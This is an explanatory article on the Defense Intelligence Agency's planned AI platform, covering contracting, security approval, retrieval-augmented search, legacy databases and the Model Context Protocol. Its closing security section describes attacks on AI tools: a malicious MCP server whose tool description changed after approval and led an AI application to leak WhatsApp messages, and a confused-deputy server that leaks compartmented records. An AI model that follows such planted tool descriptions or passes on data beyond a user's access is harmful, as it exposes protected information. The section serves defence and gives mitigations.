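Pentagon officials consider OTAs a better fit for existing commercial products. This objection therefore matters less for a chatbot licence that other customers also buy than for custom work, such as connecting an AI tool to an old DIA database, which has no market price for comparison.

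The effect on competition is harder to measure. Ten recipients took 57% of the $62.9 billion that the Pentagon committed through OTAs from 2021 to 2024, but that share may overstate concentration because four of the ten were consortium managers, who pass most of the money on to members. The follow-on rule is a clearer problem, since a rival with a better model a year later may get no chance to bid.

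Some OTAs also let the company withdraw without the government's consent, which a contractor generally can't do under a standard contract. The DIA would need to negotiate the withdrawal terms carefully, because the June 2026 White House memorandum requires agencies to stop suppliers from disabling AI systems the agencies depend on.

Negotiating such terms takes experienced officials, and one Pentagon component told GAO that it had turned down requests for production OTAs because it had too few of these officials. The DIA may have had the same shortage after years without using OTAs.

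Outside auditors have limited access too. An OTA must normally let GAO inspect the records only if payments exceed $5 million, and a company is exempt if it had no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year. The DIA hasn't published the value of its agreements, so it isn't clear how many GAO could inspect under this rule.

### Why doesn't a fast contract mean fast deployment?

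The Pentagon's system for background investigations shows that an OTA doesn't guarantee fast deployment. The Pentagon awarded a prototype OTA for the system in 2018, and the agency in charge planned to deploy it fully in 2019. After several delays, the agency signed a production OTA in 2021 and had committed $324 million under it by April 2025. GAO had found that the programme lacked a reliable schedule and cost estimate. Pentagon officials told GAO that a good OTA can't fix a badly planned purchase.

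After signing an OTA to buy software, the DIA still needs an authority to operate, which is a senior official's written decision that the security risk of running the system on a particular network is acceptable. The system's owners first document what it does and what it connects to, and put the required security controls in place. Assessors then test those controls and report any weaknesses. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse.

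JWICS, a top-secret network, is separate from the public internet, so a supplier can't give analysts an account on its commercial service. The model has to run on approved classified computers, and staff have to bring in updates through controlled transfers. A major change to the system may also need another security review, which is a problem when companies release new models every few months.

Kinney said in Tampa that AI agents would need further work on compliance, security and zero trust, which his staff would handle with the chief information officer's team, DefenseScoop reported. Under zero trust, a network checks every user, device and request instead of trusting whatever is already inside.

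If the DIA had started buying a component on the first day of the 90-day sprint and matched its 40-day purchase, it would have had only 50 days left to install it, test it and get it approved. So the agency probably relied mostly on products it had already bought or systems that were already approved.

The platform could make later approvals quicker. If the gateway has its own authority to operate, a new tool installed behind it can reuse the gateway's controls for functions such as log-ins and record-keeping, so assessors can concentrate on what is new. The DIA hasn't published how long security approval took for ChatDIA or any other AI tool, so outsiders can't tell whether buying the software or approving it takes longer.

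## What would the platform contain, and how would it answer an analyst's question?

Kinney wants the platform to answer an analyst's question by querying a language model, the DIA's documents and some of its older databases together and aggregating the results, GovCIO Media & Research reported. Currently, an analyst may have to search each of these separately and combine the results by hand. One of the platform's four planned parts is a document search that would use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant internal documents and gives them to a language model to answer from. The others are the ChatDIA Gateway, the MCP connection to some legacy datasets and the collection management capability.

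The DIA hasn't published a design for any of the four, but RAG, gateways and database connections are common in other organisations and mostly work in similar ways.

### How RAG finds a document

A language model learns from text that its developers gathered up to a certain date, much of it from the public internet. It can't have learned what is in a top-secret report, or in one that somebody wrote this morning. The DIA could train a model further on its own reports, but it would have to keep doing so as new ones arrived, and it would struggle to stop the model from repeating a secret to someone without the right clearance. RAG leaves the model unchanged and supplies the relevant text with each question:

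1. In advance, software splits every document into passages, often of a few hundred words each.
2. An embedding model, an AI model that represents meaning as numbers, turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Passages with similar meanings should get similar vectors.
3. A database stores the vectors with the passages and details such as the date and classification.
4. When an analyst asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector.
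5. Software compares this vector with the stored ones and picks out the closest passages.
6. The language model receives the question and those passages, and writes an answer.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors *a* and *b*, the formula is:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. If every vector has a length of 1, the bottom is also 1, so the score is just the dot product.

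Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. The question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the database holds three passages:

| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

If the system retrieves the best two, the language model gets A and B. It never receives C.

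### How a relevant passage gets missed

C may be the passage with the answer. If the analyst asked how many launchers a certain brigade has, A might describe the brigade's history, B might describe launchers in general, and C might read, "It received twelve of them in April." When the software split the document, it put the previous sentence, which named the brigade and the launchers, in another passage, so C on its own doesn't look much like the question. Without C, a good model would reply that it can't find the number, but a worse one might guess.

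Retrieving three passages would solve the problem here. But in a collection of several million passages, C might rank 400th. Sending the model hundreds of passages takes more computing time and can bury the useful sentence among irrelevant ones.

Code names cause a similar problem, because an embedding model trained on public text is unlikely to place an internal code name close to the weapon it stands for. Engineers can add an ordinary keyword search, which is better at matching exact terms such as a ship's hull number. They can also overlap passages, so that a sentence stays with the text around it, or use a second model to re-rank the top hundred candidates. These measures help, but they add work and delay, and they can't find documents that haven't been loaded into the platform.

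A high score also doesn't mean that a passage is true or current. An old report that launchers are at a base may score higher than last week's report that they have left, because its wording is closer to the question. RAG is also badly suited to counting. If the answer depends on facts in 40 reports and the system retrieves ten passages, the model will probably get the total wrong even if it interprets all ten correctly.

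Recall and precision measure how well retrieval works. Recall is the share of relevant passages that the system finds, and precision is the share of the passages it finds that are relevant. If A and C are the relevant passages in the example, retrieving A and B gives 50% for both.

A system is more likely to miss something when an answer depends on several documents. If it finds any given passage 90% of the time and its misses are independent, it will find all three passages needed for a question only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). So a tool that does well on simple look-ups can still be unreliable for intelligence analysis, which often requires combining many reports.

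The DIA could measure how often analysts would get an incomplete set of documents by having them write test questions and mark the relevant passages in advance. It hasn't published any such results for ChatDIA. Even with the right passages, a model's answer can misrepresent them, so the DIA would need to check separately whether the citations support the answer.

### Why are old databases hard to use?

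Many older datasets are probably tables, which usually need a different method. The language model receives a description of the tables and their columns and writes a query in a database language such as SQL. Other software runs the query and returns the matching rows, and the model puts the result into words. At the DIA, MCP would carry the request and the result between the AI tool and the database.

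A database query can count 40 records exactly, which RAG can't do reliably, but a query's mistakes are harder to notice. For example, an old table of launchers might have a column headed STAT in which the code 3 means "scrapped", with the only explanation in a manual from 1998. A query that ignored this column could count 14 launchers without producing an error, even though five of them had been scrapped.

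Engineers can reduce this risk by writing a clear description of every column for the model, or by testing a set of fixed queries and letting the model fill in only details such as the place and date. Fixed queries are safer, but they can answer only questions that somebody anticipated. They would probably be the better choice for a first release with a 90-day deadline.

Intelligence databases have further problems:

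- **Formats.** One database may record 3 April 2009 as 03/04/2009 and another as 04/03/2009. Two offices may spell the same Russian or Arabic name differently. Software that compares the two databases will then miss real matches or produce false ones.
- **Markings.** US intelligence reports normally show the classification of each paragraph and any limits on who may receive it. An old database may have just one marking for everything in it. An answer that combines records has to carry the strictest restrictions of any of them, so crude markings can make a harmless fact difficult to share.
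- **Access rules.** Some older systems check users at log-in and then show them everything. If an AI tool connects through a single powerful account, an analyst may receive records that he or she could not have opened directly.

Mathew, the agency's chief information officer, has said that you "cannot do AI unless you do data correctly", and he has described a remedy for the access problem. Nobody has access to a dataset by default. The agency tags, catalogues and encrypts the data, and central policies determine which users can open it. The protection stays in place even when data leaves its original store, according to DefenseScoop.

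Tagging a new report is fairly easy because its author knows what is in it. Tagging 20 years of old records is harder because somebody has to work out the right tags afterwards, and the people who built the database may have retired. Mathew also said that about 22% of the DIA's specialised network and software engineers had left in a recent workforce reduction. That loss may be one reason Kinney has promised to connect only "certain" datasets.

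Mathew wants to handle the mismatched names with entity resolution, which means working out which records refer to the same person, place or object. He put it last of three steps, after the access policies and the system that lets different components pull data. If the DIA follows that order, its AI tools could have access to two databases for some time before any software can match their records of the same ship.

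### What does an AI gateway do?

An AI gateway is software that every request passes through between the user and the model. A typical gateway checks who is asking, then chooses a model, perhaps a small one for a summary and a larger one for a difficult question. It also limits, for example, how many requests a person can make in an hour or which models may handle which data, and it logs the questions and answers.

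The limits matter more on a top-secret network than in an ordinary company, because the agency can't rent more computing power from a public cloud service when demand rises. Before the DIA changes models, its staff could test the new one by running a few thousand logged questions through it and comparing the answers. But anyone who read the logs could learn what the agency is worried about, so they need as much protection as the reports themselves. If every tool depends on the gateway, a fault in it can stop them all.

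The agency might need a separate copy of the gateway on each network rather than a single one for the whole agency. DefenseScoop reported that the DIA, in a request to companies for AI testing tools, said its AI could operate in several security domains and at several classification levels, with suitable isolation for each. With separate copies, an analyst working on a secret-level network couldn't use the gateway there to reach a top-secret dataset.

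### Where collection management comes in

When the agency's existing documents and databases don't contain the answer to a question, somebody may need to point a satellite at a port, intercept a signal or ask a human source. There is never enough collection capacity for every request, so collection managers have to rank the requests and match them to what is available.

The DIA's director is the Defense Collection Manager under the Department of Defense's *DoD Intelligence Collection Management* (2012), an instruction last amended in 2020. The director sets priorities for collection requirements across the military and makes sure that valid ones enter the right tasking system. Combatant commands submit their collection plans and most important questions. After collection, the director assesses whether the results met the need and recommends changes.

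The same instruction puts the DIA's director in charge of data standards for collection management software, so the agency can set the format that the commands' tools have to follow. It may not have this advantage with other old systems.

No report describes what the platform's collection management capability would do. CISA's *All-Source Collection Management*, the US cybersecurity agency's list of tasks for this job, suggests where software could help. The tasks include comparing the available assets with demand, drawing up collection plans, allocating assets and sending out tasking messages. A simple tool might find duplicate requests, such as two commands asking for the same photograph, or draft the paperwork for a new request. A more advanced tool would recommend which sensor to use. None of the August reports mentions the platform tasking a sensor by itself.

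The modest version seems like the better place to start because a person can check in seconds whether two requests are duplicates. A recommendation to move a scarce sensor is harder to check because it depends on how much the other requests matter. The Pentagon's instruction already requires collection managers to measure how well their strategies work, so the DIA should have some figures to compare with any new tool's results.

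### One question from start to finish

This example shows how the parts could work together. The DIA's design may differ, and the base, launchers and reports are fictional. In October, an analyst on JWICS asks how many missile launchers at a foreign base are ready to fire.

1. The gateway confirms the analyst's identity and permissions, logs the question and sends it to a model that the agency has approved for top-secret work.
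2. The model requests two searches, one of recent reports and one of an old database of military equipment.
3. The document search excludes reports that the analyst isn't allowed to read and returns the two closest passages. According to a July report, four launchers have left the base. According to an August report, two launchers belonging to the base's unit are under repair.
4. The database connection runs a query with the analyst's own permissions. It returns 12 launchers at the base, in a record that somebody last updated in May.
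5. The model combines the results. Twelve minus four leaves eight at the base. If the two under repair are still there, six are ready. If they are among the four that left, all eight may be ready.
6. The analyst receives an answer of "six to eight", with the sources, their dates and the strictest marking that applies to any of them. The gateway logs the answer.

A model that simply subtracted both numbers would reply "six", hiding the uncertainty. An error could also occur earlier, in the document search. Suppose the search misses a September report that all four launchers have returned, because the report uses another name for the base. All 12 launchers would then be at the base, and at least ten would be ready unless something else had changed. The platform would still answer "six to eight", cite genuine sources, and report no fault.

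The analyst might notice that the newest source is from August and ask for a fresh satellite image. The collection management capability could check whether another office has already requested one and draft a request for a human collection manager to rank. But the September report was already in the agency's files, so a retrieval error can waste satellite time as well as spoil an answer.

A second search with different wording would be a better check than asking a second model. If both models receive the same incomplete passages, they will probably give the same wrong answer.

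### What does Kinney mean by "plug and play"?

Kinney wants to be able to add or replace one part of the platform without rebuilding the rest. In Bethesda, he also called for open APIs. "It's not about buying things necessarily and deploying them," he said, according to AFCEA.

Mathew has argued for modular systems for much the same reason, and to avoid being stuck with one supplier under a long contract. Aaron Bedrowski of the contractor GDIT, who shared the stage with Mathew, said new products arrive so quickly that "by the time you're in the integration, something new comes out".

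Some parts are much easier to replace than others. A language model is among the easiest, since it takes in text and returns text, although the DIA would still have to test the new one. The embedding model behind the document search is harder to replace. Vectors from two embedding models generally aren't comparable, so the agency would have to recalculate the vector of every stored passage. At 1,000 passages a second, a collection of 100 million would take about 28 hours. That is manageable, but staff would also have to test the search again, because it would miss different passages than before.

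A standard connection to the old databases lets a new tool send a query and receive rows, but the tool also needs an explanation of what the codes mean, such as that code 3 means "scrapped". If the DIA's engineers put these explanations in the connection itself, rather than in the settings of one supplier's product, every later tool can use them and the agency won't have to redo the work when it replaces that product.

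## What is the Model Context Protocol, and what does adopting it involve?

MCP is a set of rules for the messages between an AI application and the software that gives it data or carries out tasks for it. To adopt it, an organisation builds or buys a small program for each dataset, which any AI application that follows the rules can then use. For the DIA, handling the messages is probably easier than deciding which queries each old database should accept and who may see the results.

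### Why use a common standard?

When Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, it described the problem: "Every new data source requires its own custom implementation." If an agency has five AI applications that each need the same 20 datasets, its engineers may have to build 5 × 20 = 100 custom connectors. With a shared standard, they need client software for each application and a server for each dataset, or 5 + 20 = 25 pieces. Adding a sixth application would then require one more client instead of 20 more connectors.

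This arithmetic overstates the benefit of MCP in some ways. Few applications need every dataset, so 100 is a maximum. An agency with one application would save nothing, since it would need 20 connectors without the standard and 21 pieces with it. ChatDIA is the only such application the DIA has named, so the case for MCP depends largely on the agents and other tools the agency hopes to add.

Custom connectors and MCP servers also differ in size. A connector may only have to handle one kind of query for one office, while a good server has to work for users its builders don't know. With either method, someone has to find out what the columns in an old database mean.

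The DIA could get the same saving by inventing its own standard. But many commercial AI products already include an MCP client, so with MCP the agency may only have to build the servers.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. One of its pages, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), defines three roles:

- The **host** is the AI application that a person uses. It manages the connections, enforces permissions and keeps the conversation. At the DIA, this could be ChatDIA.
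- A **client** is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. A host connected to 20 servers runs 20 clients, usually from the same code.
- A **server** is a program that offers data or functions. It can run on the same computer as the host or somewhere else on the network.

The language model, which has none of these roles, produces text that names a function and the values to use. The host turns that text into a request, which it can check or refuse before sending, so the model never contacts the database. The host also withholds the full conversation from the servers, which are meant to receive only what they need, but the model may still put a sensitive detail into a search term.

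A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as a database search. Resources are pieces of data with an address, such as a file. Prompts are templates for instructions. For an old equipment database, a tool could run searches, and a resource could be the manual that explains the database's codes.

Messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a general standard for requests between programs. It uses JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists three types of message: a request, a response that carries the same ID as its request, and a notification, which gets no reply.

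### One request to a facilities database

Suppose an analyst wants to know which naval bases in the fictional country of Arvenia have records updated since the start of 2025. The exchange could go like this:

1. The client asks the server which versions and features it supports. This step is optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026). The server also gives a name for itself, but nothing in the protocol verifies it.
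2. The client requests a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which sets out the values that the tool accepts. The server can show different tools to users with different permissions.
3. The host gives the model the question and the tool descriptions. The model picks a tool and fills in the values.
4. The client sends the request, the server searches the database, and the client receives the result.
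5. The host passes the result to the model, which writes the answer.

This is the request in step 4, modelled on the examples in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_facilities",
    "arguments": {
      "country": "Arvenia",
      "type": "naval base",
      "updated_since": "2025-01-01"
    },
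    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `jsonrpc` | The version of the message format |
| `id` | A number that lets the client match the reply to this request |
| `method` | The type of request, here an instruction to run a tool |
| `params` | The details of the request |
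| `name` | The tool to run |
| `arguments` | The values that the model filled in, which the server must check |
| `_meta` | Information about the message: the protocol version, and any optional features the client supports (here, none) |

The server might reply:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "1 record: Port Selm. Updated 2025-03-03. SECRET."
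      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The `id` matches the request, `resultType` shows that the server has finished, and `content` holds the answer. If the model had put the date in the wrong format, `isError` would be `true` and the text could explain the mistake so that the model could try again. Some clients declare in `_meta` that they can put a server's follow-up questions to the user. This client didn't, so a server that couldn't continue without an answer would have to return an error. With that declaration, the server could have set `resultType` to `input_required` and sent a question, such as whether to include disused bases. The host would have put the question to the analyst, and the client would have repeated the request with the answer attached.

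These fields lack two things that matter to an intelligence agency. The first is the analyst's identity. When messages travel over HTTP, the protocol used for web traffic, an access token sent with the request can show who is asking and what that person may do. The specification recommends a method for this but doesn't require it.

The other is a standard label for classification. In the example, "SECRET" is a word in a sentence, which the model could omit from its answer. The standard labels cover only the content's intended audience, priority and modification time. The DIA could add its own label, because the specification allows private metadata, but every host would have to be programmed to interpret it.

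### How an Anthropic project became a shared standard

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic. Most early adopters made programming tools. By December 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot also supported it, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

People usually judge MCP's popularity by downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build clients and servers. The maintainers counted 97 million monthly downloads in December 2025. Their July 2026 announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), puts the figure at close to half a billion, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives "400M". Neither figure is a count of users, since automated systems download the same library repeatedly.

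More telling, competitors work on the protocol themselves. Google claims to have led the effort behind the biggest change in the July version, and the core maintainers' update, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported that a senior engineer at Amazon Web Services joined them in April 2026. The National Security Agency, which advises the US government on securing its networks, calls MCP the "de facto standard" for communication between AI services in its otherwise critical *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

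On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Its board decides on budgets, members and new projects. MCP's maintainers kept control of its technical direction, according to their statement on the transfer, Model Context Protocol (2025).

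The protocol has changed a lot in two years. The first version had no full method for controlling access. The March 2025 version added one based on OAuth, the widely used standard for access tokens. The June 2025 version added structured results, which software can read more reliably than sentences, and a way for a server to request information from the user. The November 2025 version added experimental support for long-running jobs.

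The July 2026 version made MCP stateless, meaning each request carries everything the server needs to process it, so any running copy of the server can answer. Under the November version, a client connecting over HTTP started with a handshake and could receive a session ID that tied it to one copy. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists a new rule that HTTP requests must include the method and tool name in their headers. This could let the ChatDIA Gateway block a forbidden tool without reading the whole message.

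The timing was awkward for the DIA, because the final text came out only 15 days before Kinney spoke in Tampa. But the maintainers had frozen the draft on 21 May, according to their preview of the release (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the agency could have started designing for the new version about two months before the final text. None of the August reports names the version the DIA used. Servers built to the November 2025 version would still work with clients that support both versions, but the DIA would eventually have to update them.

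According to the Model Context Protocol's roadmap of November 2026, the next version is due on 30 March 2027, and the maintainers then plan a release every six months. They have promised to announce a feature's removal at least 12 months in advance. The DIA will probably skip some releases, because updates are slow to reach a top-secret network.

### What does "open" cover, and who can change MCP?

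The specification and code use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read them, build on them for free, modify them and sell the result. The DIA can copy the SDKs onto a classified network and run them there without any connection to Anthropic or the foundation.

Products that use MCP don't have to be open themselves. A company can sell a closed AI application that includes an MCP client, or charge for a server whose code nobody else may inspect.

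Anyone can propose a change to the specification. A group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, appoint and remove the core maintainers and can veto any decision. The protocol's governance rules reserve no seats for companies, because maintainers serve as individuals and keep their positions if they change employers. The proposal behind these rules, in the protocol's archive, gives preventing "capture by any single organization" as one reason for them.

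Changing MCP's governance rules requires a proposal from a lead maintainer, votes from two-thirds of the core maintainers, and approval from a Linux Foundation company. Anthropic therefore can't formally take MCP back, but one of the two people with a veto invented MCP at Anthropic. Employers can also influence MCP informally, since they pay many of the people who work on it.

The DIA has no special say in how the protocol changes. If it wanted a standard field for classification, its staff or a contractor would have to argue for one in public, and the maintainers record their decisions on Discord, a chat service. But nobody can force a new version on the agency, because a change to the published text doesn't alter software already running on JWICS. The main pressure to upgrade would come from suppliers, if they stopped supporting the version the DIA uses.

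### What would the DIA have to do for one old dataset?

For a single database of military facilities, the work could go as follows:

1. **Find out what the data means.** Engineers need the database's owner, the old manuals and someone who has used it. They have to learn, for example, whether "updated" is the date when a clerk edited the record or the date of the satellite image behind it.
2. **Choose the permitted queries.** Each becomes a tool, such as `find_facilities` or `get_facility_history`. The schema can limit the facility type to a fixed list. The server should connect through a read-only account, so that a faulty request can't alter a record.
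3. **Carry over the access rules.** The server has to establish which analyst is asking and filter the records to match. If the old system only checked people at log-in, it has no finer rules to copy, and the agency must write them. Even the wording of a refusal matters, because "access denied" reveals that a record exists.
4. **Build the server.** An SDK handles most of the message format. The specification requires servers to check inputs, control access, limit the number of requests and clean up outputs, but it leaves the methods to the developer. At the DIA, each record should also come back with its number, date and marking.
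5. **Test it.** Testers can compare results with answers they already know, and repeat the same query from accounts with different clearances. They should also put a few hundred questions in analysts' own words to the model, and count how often it picks the right tool and values.
6. **Get approval and monitor it.** The server needs an authority to operate. After that, somebody has to keep logs, look for unusual requests and rerun the tests whenever the database, server or model changes.

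One shortcut at step 2 is to build a single tool that accepts database queries written by the model, such as `execute_sql`, an example in the specification. This takes much less time than building a set of fixed queries, but the tool could expose every column its account can read.

Step 3 could take the longest. The NSA document, written two months before the current version of the protocol, notes that the protocol leaves access control and audit logging largely to whoever builds the system. Some help has since come from a now-stable extension, described in Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp*, that lets an organisation grant access to servers centrally through the identity system it uses for log-ins. The extension may control whether an analyst can reach the facilities server, but it can't control which of 50,000 records the analyst may see unless the records have usable tags.

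Connecting more datasets also makes the tools harder to manage. If 20 servers offer ten tools each, the host has to give the model 200 descriptions, and some will look alike. Two servers may even use the same name, such as `search`, for different tools. The specification suggests that hosts add a prefix to tell them apart. The maintainers are also working on a way for clients to discover tools only as they need them.

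With the SDKs and a well-documented database, a small team could plausibly finish all six steps except the security approval, which it doesn't control, within a 90-day sprint. The work might take much longer if the database has no manual and nobody left who knows it well.

### Easier to replace, but not interchangeable

Suppose the DIA has built 20 MCP servers and wants to replace the company that supplies its chatbot. If the new product includes an MCP client, it can use the same servers. The agency doesn't have to pay for 20 new connectors, so the old supplier can't use that cost to justify a higher price. The DIA would still have to move saved instructions, user settings and logs, which MCP doesn't standardise.

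Before buying, the agency should also ask what a supplier means by "supports MCP". Products may follow different versions of the protocol, and much of it is optional. A client could run tools but have no way to show the analyst a server's follow-up question.

MCP also doesn't reconcile data from different sources. One database might list a base as "Port Selm" and call it active only if ships use it, while another lists it as "Selm Harbour" and calls it active if any staff remain there. A schema can require the status to be either "active" or "closed", but it can't ensure that two offices use the same definition of "active". Even if both servers return valid messages, the model could count one base as two or report a contradiction that isn't there.

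Models also differ in how they use tools. Given the same question and tools, one model might search for "Arvenia" and another for "Republic of Arvenia". If the server recognises only the short name, the second model gets no records and may report to the analyst that the country has no naval bases. A server that returned an error and a list of valid names would prevent this failure. Careful server design therefore makes changing models safer, but the agency would still have to rerun its tests.

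### How would agents communicate with each other?

MCP connects an agent to a tool. Kinney also wants agents to work with other agents, and he expects a focus on both kinds of connection in the next two to five years, DefenseScoop reported. The best-known standard for connecting agents to each other is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

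In Kinney's example, a collection management agent needs help from a logistics agent. The first agent could use MCP to search a fuel database itself, or use A2A to ask the logistics agent whether fuel can reach a port by Friday and let that agent work out the answer.

Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that A2A standardises four things for this. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A message carries the request. A task tracks the work through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed". An artifact is the finished product, perhaps a delivery plan. The logistics agent would probably use MCP to query its own databases.

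The requesting agent doesn't see the other agent's tools, memory or plan. This is convenient when different companies built the two agents, but it causes difficulty for an agency that has to explain where its answers came from. The DIA would have to require sources in every artifact, because the artifact may be all the requesting agent receives.

The A2A project advises using MCP for tools and A2A for agents, but the two overlap. A developer can present a whole agent as a single MCP tool. MCP also has an extension for long jobs, in which the client receives a reference number and checks back later. MCP might be enough if the DIA built and controlled all the agents. A2A becomes more useful when separate commands or suppliers own the agents.

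None of the August reports mentions A2A, and the DIA has little reason to commit to it yet. A2A's first stable version came out only in March 2026, and Ghumare warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong in the details.

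## What security risks does the protocol bring to a classified network?

The main risk for the DIA is that an MCP server will give an AI tool records that the analyst using it isn't allowed to see. The protocol offers an optional part of the solution, but the agency's engineers have to build the rest for every dataset. The other big risk is hostile text inside the documents the agency collects, which the available defences only partly address.

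The NSA (2026) gave the fullest official account of these risks in an information sheet on MCP, released on 20 May, 12 weeks before Kinney spoke in Tampa. It tells adopters to "proceed with caution" because security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", but it doesn't advise against using MCP.

### What does the NSA warn about?

**Access control can be weak.** A server can run without checking who is asking. Many that do check don't separate permission to read a record from permission to change or delete it. The NSA's example is the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Users gave it blanket access to their projects, so a malicious tool could copy private material into a public project. The NSA recommends giving each server only the access it needs, and keeping tools for sensitive data apart from tools for public data.

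**Poor approval steps.** A user may have to approve a server before an AI application connects to it, but the server's owner can often change the server afterward without asking again. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious server that showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it with a harmful one after its second use. The new description led the AI application to reveal WhatsApp messages from a separate, trusted server. The NSA recommends strictly reviewing MCP servers' code, running the servers locally where possible and keeping an internal registry of approved ones. The DIA could also store a copy of each approved description and block any server whose description changes.

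Programs using the protocol convert data into text to send it and convert it back on arrival. If the receiving program runs part of that text as a command, an attacker may be able to take control of the program. The NSA recommends checking the type, size and range of every value. It also recommends running each tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a compromised tool away from the rest of the system.

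Badly managed credentials could let a thief pose as an analyst. Many servers accept a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The NSA objects that the core specification neither requires tokens to expire nor sets rules for cancelling them. The NSA recommends cryptographically signing messages and giving them an expiry time, so that a copied request soon stops working.

Many implementations record little or nothing in their audit logs, which makes it hard to work out afterwards what an intruder saw. The NSA recommends logging every tool call, with the exact values and the identities involved, and storing a hash of the result where feasible. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data that would no longer match if somebody altered the result.

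The NSA also warns that floods of requests or needlessly complex tasks can exhaust a server. That could matter more on JWICS, where extra computing power is harder to get.

### Why does the burden fall on the DIA?

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (November 2025 version) sets out principles on user consent, privacy and tool safety, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The protocol fixes only the form of messages, which doesn't show whether the host asked the user before sending a request or whether the server checked the user's permissions before replying.

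Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current version, still lists access control as "OPTIONAL". There is a reasonable case for this, since a program that reads public weather data on one laptop doesn't need a log-in system, and an agency with its own identity system may not want a second one. But developers in a hurry tend to skip optional steps.

### How common are the weaknesses?

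Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers they examined closely were tests or demonstrations, so the figure overstates the harm. But one was an internal customer database that a company had left open by mistake, exposing more than 5,000 records.

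The team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the access-token standard, and found at least one flaw in every one. The sample included only servers that let unknown AI applications register themselves, and the researchers had to exclude 316 servers with strict corporate access controls. Flaws in self-registration affected 96.6% of the sample. The risk to the DIA is lower than these results suggest, because it knows which applications it runs and can register them in advance and turn self-registration off.

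*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested how 414 internet-facing servers behaved in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Almost 92% of the servers lacked OAuth, although some servers use other methods, such as fixed keys. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 24 confirmed flaws from public records, most of them rated critical or high. Researchers are probably more likely to report severe flaws, so the ratings may not be typical. The flaws also affected clients and SDKs, so the DIA can't assume that the standard code libraries are safe.

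*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers and proposes putting security guidance in the tool descriptions that a model receives. The flaws would remain in the servers' code, and someone who contacts a server directly could still exploit them. The guidance could be a useful extra layer for the DIA but would be a poor substitute for fixing the servers.

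### What does isolation from the internet solve?

JWICS is isolated from the internet, so strangers can't scan the DIA's servers as these researchers did, and a compromised tool can't send documents straight to an outside website.

Isolation protects much less against mistakes made inside the network. An engineer with a 90-day deadline might connect a server through an administrator's account and forget to narrow its access later, or leave a test server running. The exposed customer database was a similar mistake. The NSA recommends regularly scanning local networks for MCP servers that have no log-in or that nobody approved. Isolation also doesn't keep out a malicious insider who already has a JWICS account.

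Isolating a network can slow repairs because updates take longer to reach it. The NSA wants organisations to keep an inventory of their MCP servers, with versions and past fixes, so they can quickly find the ones affected by a new flaw.

### An analyst without access to the best source

Agencies divide some classified information into compartments, and even people with a top-secret clearance need specific approval to see what is in each one. In a hypothetical example, an analyst has access to the Alder compartment but not to Birch. She asks whether a submarine at Port Selm in Arvenia can put to sea. The reports she can read show only that it is in port. A Birch report shows that its propeller is damaged.

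Suppose the MCP server uses a single account that can open both compartments, and the DIA has instructed the model to withhold anything the analyst is not allowed to see. The search returns the Birch report. The model might leave out the report and still answer "probably not", which gives away the finding. The report's text is also now in the conversation, and perhaps in the gateway's log. Security engineers call such a server a confused deputy, because someone with little access can get it to use its greater access on their behalf.

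So the check must occur before the record leaves the server, and preferably inside the database:

1. The client sends the analyst's access token with the request.
2. The server confirms that the token is valid, hasn't expired and is meant for this particular server.
3. The server looks up the analyst's compartments and limits the query to records she may read.
4. The database returns only those records, so the model never receives the Birch report.

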